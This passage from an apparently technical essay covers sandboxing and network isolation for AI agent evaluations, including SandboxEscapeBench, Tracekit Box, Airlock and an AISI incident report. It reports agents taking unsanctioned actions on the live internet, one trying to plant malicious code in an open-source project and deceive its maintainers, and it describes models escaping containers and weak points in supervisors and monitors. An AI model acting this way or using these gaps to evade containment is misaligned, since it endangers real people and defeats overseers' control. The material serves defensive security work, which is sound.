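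Inspect runs outside the sandbox. When the model requests a command, Inspect sends it to the sandbox, collects the output and returns the output to the model. Code in the sandbox therefore doesn't need the model provider's API key and has no direct access to the test's records. Output still crosses the sandbox boundary, and AISI acknowledged that an agent might one day use that output to attack Inspect.

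The toolkit offered three kinds of sandbox.

| Plugin | Where the model's commands run | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Compose | One or more containers on a single computer | Getting started quickly |
| Kubernetes | Containers in a cluster | Larger and more complex environments |
| Proxmox | Virtual machines | High-risk evaluations |

Proxmox is an open-source system for managing virtual machines. It uses QEMU and KVM, the combination that GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from in August 2026. AISI had described the Proxmox option as strong a year earlier, which was reasonable at the time, but testing the best hacking models today requires further protection around it. Inspect has since gained more options, including an AISI plugin that runs each sandbox as an EC2 instance.

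An evaluator using Docker can easily give an agent internet access by accident. According to Inspect's *Sandboxing* documentation, the default container has no network access. However, a custom configuration file, even one written only to raise the memory limit, replaces all the default settings. Docker then allows outgoing internet access unless the new file disables it.

Inspect is stricter about files. It blocks a Docker sandbox from writing to a folder on the host unless the evaluator explicitly overrides the rule, because a malicious agent could use the folder to change the settings of later tests. The sandbox confines only the work that a tool sends to it. The tool's own code runs alongside Inspect, so a badly written tool that runs the model's Python code directly would bypass the sandbox.

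### Three separate choices

AISI published a protocol with the toolkit to help evaluators decide how much isolation a test needs. It classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code at all.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to the host or damaging it.
- **Network:** which other systems the model can contact, including those on the internet.

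The levels on these axes are numbered. Andronchik and Lokhmakov labelled the threat model for their sandbox study T0.H2.N2. It has one operator, hostile code and no outside network. The letters presumably stand for tooling, host and network. The number of operators has little to do with tools, so T0 more likely means that nothing restricts the tools, which would suit a study of hostile code.

AISI advises stronger isolation for more capable models and riskier tests. It leaves the decision for each test to the senior person responsible and the technical lead. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the protocol.

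| Evaluation | Tools | Host isolation | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer chemistry questions | None | No sandbox needed | None |
| Summarise current news | A tool that reads web pages | Ordinary container | Public websites |
| Fix bugs in a familiar program | Command line and file editor | gVisor or a microVM | None, with packages installed beforehand |
| Attack a simulated company | Command line and hacking tools | Virtual machine on a computer with nothing else of value | The simulated company only |

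The news test needs the widest network access, but a modest host boundary is enough because the model can't run code. The hacking test needs the strongest host boundary and has no obvious need to contact real companies. Using a single overall level of security for both would make either the news test unworkable or the hacking test unsafe.

### A virtual machine around the container under test

A test of whether a model can break out of a container is dangerous if it succeeds, because the model would then be loose on the evaluator's computer. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, avoided this by placing the container inside a virtual machine. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, works as follows:

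1. Inspect creates a virtual machine and puts a file containing a secret phrase in it.
2. It starts a container inside the virtual machine. The container can't normally open the file, but the researchers have deliberately left a known weakness in the set-up.
3. Inspect sends the model's commands into the container.
4. The model passes if it submits the secret phrase, which it should be able to read only by escaping from the container.

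A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, while Inspect runs outside it. The researchers are testing the container and rely on the virtual machine as the security boundary. They can therefore give the virtual machine a kernel with a known flaw, since a model that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. If a model crashes the virtual machine, only that attempt is lost.

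AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported in March 2026 that leading models often escaped from badly configured containers but failed the hardest tasks. Newer models have since surpassed that result.

The design follows the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Marchand and colleagues cite. The centre says a container alone is generally not a strong boundary. It recommends at least a hypervisor, with containers inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the software doesn't need.

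The outer virtual machine also needs careful configuration. During development, models found four unintended routes to the secret, some of which relied on the virtual machine's default settings. The researchers fixed the settings and now check the records of successful attempts for other shortcuts. The benchmark excludes escapes from the hypervisor, which is sensible for a test of containers, but an evaluator testing a model skilled at hacking should run it on a computer that holds nothing important. The EC2 option is a convenient way to do this, and it needs no nested virtualisation because the instance itself is the outer virtual machine.

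The benchmark's threat model also gives the agent internet access, which the virtual machine does not restrict. This was not an oversight, since Marchand and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure escapes, but people who use it with current models should restrict that access.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI had made a similar choice in its own hacking tests. In July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. An agent might have to find a protected piece of data in one. AISI ran seven models across both ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes what went wrong.

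Virtual machines isolated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the model developers' filters for hacking requests. Both choices were common in tests of this kind, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It now says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

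In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

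| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs were not independent. The runs were supposed to be separate, but one agent left public messages and accounts online, and later agents found and used them. An evaluator who wants independent results therefore has to isolate the runs' networks as well as their virtual machines.

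No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems. The agents were trying to finish the task, and they could look for a solution more easily on the internet. AISI is right that this was not an escape, but the incident is not evidence that the virtual machines would have withstood an attack.

AISI's instructions contributed to the problem. In several runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary before. These mistakes explain only part of what happened, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

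AISI's evidence is also mixed on whether the agents knew that the people they contacted were real. An agent that believes everything around it is part of an exercise may treat a real person as a character in it, so an open connection is riskier in a test than in ordinary work.

### Detection and changes

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then used automated searches and expert reviewers to check the records of all 122 runs.

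The response was fast, but the detection was partly lucky. The monitoring picked up an unusual kind of traffic but did not track what the agents were trying to do, so an agent that used only ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI has announced several changes:

- It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges. It already used such controls in its other evaluations.
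- Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation.
- New monitoring will watch evaluations as they run and be able to flag or block actions that are out of scope.
- Additional checks will confirm that each task is correctly described and that the agent can solve it as intended.

AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and plans an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

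The network controls are the most important of these changes, because they don't depend on anyone recognising bad behaviour in time. But they may make the tests less realistic, since a human attacker can search the web and download new tools during an attack. A model that can't do this may score lower than it would in real use. Evaluators can reduce this problem by supplying common tools in advance and simulating the websites and people that an agent might try to involve. AISI used simulations in a follow-up published in September, which found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Simulations let evaluators study this behaviour without putting real people at risk, though a model that recognises the simulation may act differently.

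### Why a stronger host boundary would not have helped

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month, they also got out through a connection provided for software, as Beardslee explains in *In AI, No One Can Hear the Sandbox Scream*.

A hypervisor doesn't limit where a guest's permitted traffic goes. Replacing AISI's virtual machines with Firecracker, or even with separate physical computers, would have left the agents just as able to contact people on the internet.

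The two cases call for different precautions. A short list of approved sites would probably have prevented most of the actions in AISI's test, as long as the list excluded sites where anyone can post. Without that condition, data can still leave through an approved domain, as it did from Claude Cowork. OpenAI's sandbox already had only a narrow route out, and the weak point was the service it connected to. Any service that a sandbox can contact needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox, especially if the service has wider network access than the agent. An evaluator can avoid some of this risk by copying the necessary packages into the sandbox before the test and then closing the connection.

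METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, which builds on Inspect, has separate settings for the host and network. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that every sandbox starts without internet access. At the "strict" level, a sandbox normally runs in gVisor or one of Amazon's Nitro Sandboxes and can contact only what the evaluator has listed. At the "standard" level, it usually runs in an ordinary container, and its network access depends on the task. Standard is the default, which seems too permissive for models of unknown ability.

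An evaluator can still give a strict sandbox access to the whole internet, which would largely recreate the conditions of AISI's July test. METR warns that "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." For high-risk tests, it recommends that a person review the agent's tool calls in real time and be able to stop the run. This is slow, and the reviewer may tire of it, as Claude Code's users did. But an evaluator has far fewer runs to supervise than a company with thousands of customers.

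Several model providers offer web search and code execution tools that run on their own servers, where the evaluator's network rules don't apply, so a model in a sandbox with no internet connection could still search the web. METR advises evaluators to treat these tools as network access and to leave them off in high-risk tests unless the test is specifically about them.

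## Airlock and Tracekit Box: placing network and credential checks outside the agent's virtual machine

The convenient place to run the program that enforces an agent's traffic rules is beside the agent, where it can identify which process is requesting a connection. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes this arrangement in OpenShell, the sandbox that NVIDIA's workspace design can add inside a virtual machine. In every sandbox, a program called the supervisor starts the agent with reduced rights, checks its traffic and adds credentials to approved requests.

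This works as long as the agent controls only its own process. The guest kernel controls every program in the virtual machine, including the supervisor. An attacker who takes over that kernel can stop the supervisor, read the credentials in its memory or give it false information. The virtual machine may still protect the host, but the attacker has the credentials and an open connection.

NVIDIA (2026) now describes a supervisor that runs completely separately from the sandbox. Two designs from late 2026, Tracekit Box and Airlock, also separate the two: they keep the virtual machine as the agent's boundary but check the agent's traffic outside it.

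### One request through Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box is an open-source system from Cygnux Labs that runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The guest can reach the host only through vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. A background program on the host, the daemon, handles everything the guest sends over vsock.

Suppose the coding agent has to read a bug report in a private GitHub project, which requires the developer's access token. The developer gives the token to the daemon and ties it to one site, api.github.com, and to one field of the request, the Authorization header. *Tracekit Box* describes what happens next:

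1. The guest receives a placeholder, which is a label followed by 32 meaningless characters. The agent's software puts it in the header as if it were the token.
2. A forwarder in the guest passes the request over vsock to a proxy on the host.
3. The proxy looks up the site's address. It refuses private addresses, the host's own known addresses and cloud metadata services, even if the operator has put them on the list of approved sites.
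4. A separate program on the host, the signer, decides whether to allow the connection and signs a record of its decision. If the site is not on the list, a person also has to approve the connection within two minutes.
5. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do this because the guest accepts certificates that the daemon issues for sites with a secret attached. It then replaces the placeholder with the real token.
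6. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub. If the token appears in the reply, the proxy removes it before passing the reply to the guest.

The real token never enters the guest, so a hijacked agent cannot copy it, but the agent can still use it through the proxy while the job runs. If the token permits deleting the project, the agent can delete the project, and the signed record will show only that someone used the token at GitHub. So the developer still needs to create a token with narrow permissions. The proxy also does not screen what the agent sends to an approved site.

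The daemon gives the guest a copy of the project without Git's internal folder or files that usually hold credentials. When the job ends, the developer can apply the agent's changes, and the signer approves or rejects each file before the daemon writes any of them. Changes to some sensitive files, such as those that control automatic builds, need the developer's explicit consent. This is safer than Docker Sandboxes' default, which lets the agent edit the developer's files directly.

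Some other agent sandboxes also keep credentials outside the sandbox, although *Tracekit Box* presents this as something they lack. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy outside the sandbox that adds secrets to requests, and Claude Cowork keeps the user's logins on the host. NVIDIA documents credential placeholders in OpenShell, but in the older version the supervisor inside the sandbox handled the real credentials, so the placeholders hid them from the agent but not from an attacker who controlled the kernel. Tracekit Box's combination of host-held credentials with a signed record that an outsider can check seems to be new.

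### What the operator still has to trust

Tracekit Box depends on the host's kernel (including KVM), Firecracker, the daemon with its proxy, and the signer. The operator must also trust anyone with administrator access to the host. An attacker who takes over the host's kernel gets the real credentials and can change the rules.

The first release does not use Firecracker's jailer, a companion program that confines the virtual machine monitor on the host. An agent that broke out through Firecracker would therefore run under the daemon's account, though Firecracker's system-call filter would still restrict it. The signer used the same account in all the published runs, so another program in that account could have forged records. Until the jailer is in place, an operator should run Tracekit Box on a machine that holds nothing else of value, with a separate account for the signer.

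The developers ran 13 scripted checks on a Linux machine with KVM, and all of them passed. One check confirmed that the guest had no network card, and another confirmed that the right site received the real token. The developers also fuzzed the code that reads data from the guest or from websites, and found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. The most serious could have sent a real secret to the wrong site. They fixed all nine before publishing the results, but software this new probably has more.

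No published study has had a capable agent try to escape Tracekit Box. The developers also did not measure how much the proxy and the signer slow the agent down. The checks show that the main features work as designed, but they are weak evidence of how well the system would withstand a determined attacker.

### Airlock's second virtual machine

Airlock, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, is meant to protect the credentials and the checks even if the host is hostile. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are areas of memory that the processor protects from other software, including the host's kernel. A host can normally read the memory of its virtual machines, but the processor prevents this for a confidential virtual machine, which runs in a trusted execution environment. The host still controls how much memory and processor time the virtual machine gets.

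Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own version of this technology. Airlock uses Arm's version. Its trusted firmware, a small layer of software beneath the operating system, controls which memory each virtual machine can use. The system can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the software a virtual machine started with. A user can check the attestation remotely before handing over a password.

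*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, because a shared one would hide both from the host but leave the supervisor within the agent's reach. The two machines run side by side, so this needs no nested virtualisation.

The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has one simulated device for network connections and one for files, and the second machine handles requests from both. The two machines exchange data through memory that the host cannot read. When the agent opens a connection, the supervisor in the second machine checks the destination, replaces any fake credential with the real one and connects through its own network card. The second machine also stores the agent's files and checks each request that reaches it, including those from the administrator of the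 agent's machine.

An optional log keeps its records in a Microsoft service outside the computer, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. When the log is on, a new encrypted web connection can open only after the service has stored a record of it.

### What the hardware does and does not guarantee

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel, and that the host's kernel and hypervisor may be helping the attacker. They trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the second machine. That is still a lot of code to trust, because the second machine runs a full Linux kernel as well as OpenShell's supervisor. They also added 629 lines to the firmware, where a mistake could leave both machines unprotected.

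The table shows whether the checks on the agent's traffic still work as the attacker gains control of more of the system.

| What the attacker controls | Checks in the agent's virtual machine | Tracekit Box | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Work | Work | Work |
| The kernel of the agent's virtual machine | Fail | Work | Work |
| The host's kernel | Fail | Fail | Work for traffic through the second machine |
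| The program that makes the checks | Fail | Fail | Fail, but log entries already stored outside survive |

In the third row, an attacker on the host can read the host's files and use any of its network connections without going through Airlock. The credentials in the second machine would still be safe, so the attacker could not use them to log in to the user's accounts.

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether an attacker took it over afterwards. The host can refuse to run either machine, because the hardware does not guarantee availability. The threat model excludes physical attacks and flaws in the processor or firmware. The agent and a hostile host might still exchange information through timing or shared parts of the processor, although Airlock reduces the opportunities. Files on disk need separate encryption and a way to detect whether the host has restored an old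 copy.

Airlock also cannot make up for loose rules, such as the open internet access in AISI's July tests.

### How much Airlock slows an agent down

Abdollahi and colleagues could not test Airlock on the hardware it needs because no commercial processor with Arm's feature was available when they wrote. They checked its functions in an emulator and estimated its speed on a small Radxa computer that imitates the missing features in software. They compared Airlock with OpenShell running entirely inside one confidential virtual machine. Both setups had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory, and Airlock gave one processor and 1 GB to its second virtual machine.

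They report losses of under 15% in file-system speed and in network delay for small messages, and a loss of half or more in bandwidth. The detailed results vary with the kind of work:

- Small writes straight to disk took 14% longer, and large ones ran 10% slower. Reads from memory were almost unaffected.
- The 15% figure leaves out writes that must reach the disk before the program continues. These took 2.5 times as long, and their throughput fell by 35%. Databases usually write this way, so a coding agent's test database could slow down noticeably.
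- A message of 64 bytes made the round trip between agent and supervisor 12% faster than before. A 256 KB message took more than twice as long.
- Bandwidth between the agent and the supervisor fell by 51% to 70%.

The loss of bandwidth would not slow downloads, because even the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits a second and the computer's network card can manage only 2.5.

The researchers also ran OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, with and without Airlock. In the table, local work excludes time the agent spent waiting for its model or remote tools such as web search.

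| Type of task | Total time without Airlock | Total time with Airlock | Change in total time | Change in local work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly disk | 66.7 s | 64.3 s | −4% | +8% |
| Mostly memory and computing | 86.0 s | 95.8 s | +11% | +33% |
| Mostly network | 104.3 s | 114.1 s | +9% | +57% |
| All | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% | +33% |

The overall slowdown was modest because the agent spent more than 70% of its time waiting for the model. The disk tasks finished sooner with Airlock only because the agent happened to take fewer steps in those runs. Turning on the outside log raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mostly because new connections had to wait for their records. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

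These figures leave out two sources of slowdown. The baseline also ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the comparison does not show how much slower Airlock would be than an ordinary virtual machine. Protecting the disk also cut the speed of large reads on the test computer from 112 to 14 MB a second. The researchers reasonably attribute this to the computer's lack of encryption hardware, and they expect a much smaller loss on production processors.

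### Who would need either design

Tracekit Box would suit a company that lets unattended agents use valuable credentials and has to show an auditor which sites the agents contacted. A company that runs agents on GitHub's build servers could try it fairly easily, because it comes as a GitHub Action. On EC2, it needs either an instance that supports nested virtualization or a physical server. Most companies should probably wait for the jailer before trusting Tracekit Box with production credentials.

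Airlock makes more sense for a laboratory that tests models able to break out of ordinary virtual machines. OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for some runs, including those that could execute code, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It says stricter security has brought great cost and delay. A 7% slowdown would be small by comparison. Airlock could also suit companies that run agents on rented servers and do not want to trust the provider's software with their credentials.

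The second machine also adds to the running cost. In the test, it had one virtual processor. Adding one for each of the 20 agents in the earlier EC2 example would raise the total from 40 virtual processors to 60 and the monthly cost from $352 to $528. The supervisor is probably idle much of the time, so sharing processors could reduce the added cost.

These buyers would have to wait for suitable Arm processors, because adapting Airlock to Intel's or AMD's would require those companies' cooperation. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes a third place for the checks. NVIDIA's Sentry runs on a separate processor on the path between the agent and its model, and can stop an agent that tries to cross its boundary. Sentry needs supported NVIDIA hardware, so it is mainly an option for large data centres.

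One person running a local agent should keep credentials out of the guest, but doesn't need Airlock or Tracekit Box to do so. Docker Sandboxes already adds the model provider's key on the host. Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access* describes another local microVM tool that keeps secrets outside the guest and lets the user review changes before they reach the real project. That tool uses libkrun, the monitor whose risk has not been measured, according to the measurement study.

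Tracekit Box's main addition is the signed record, which few individuals would have reason to show anyone. It needs Linux, so a Mac user has to run it nested inside a Linux virtual machine. It also blocks SSH connections, which many developers use to send code to GitHub.

Airlock is a poor match for most laptops, although Abdollahi and colleagues include them among its intended uses. Unlike a spare computer, it does not protect the owner's other files from an agent that escapes to the host.
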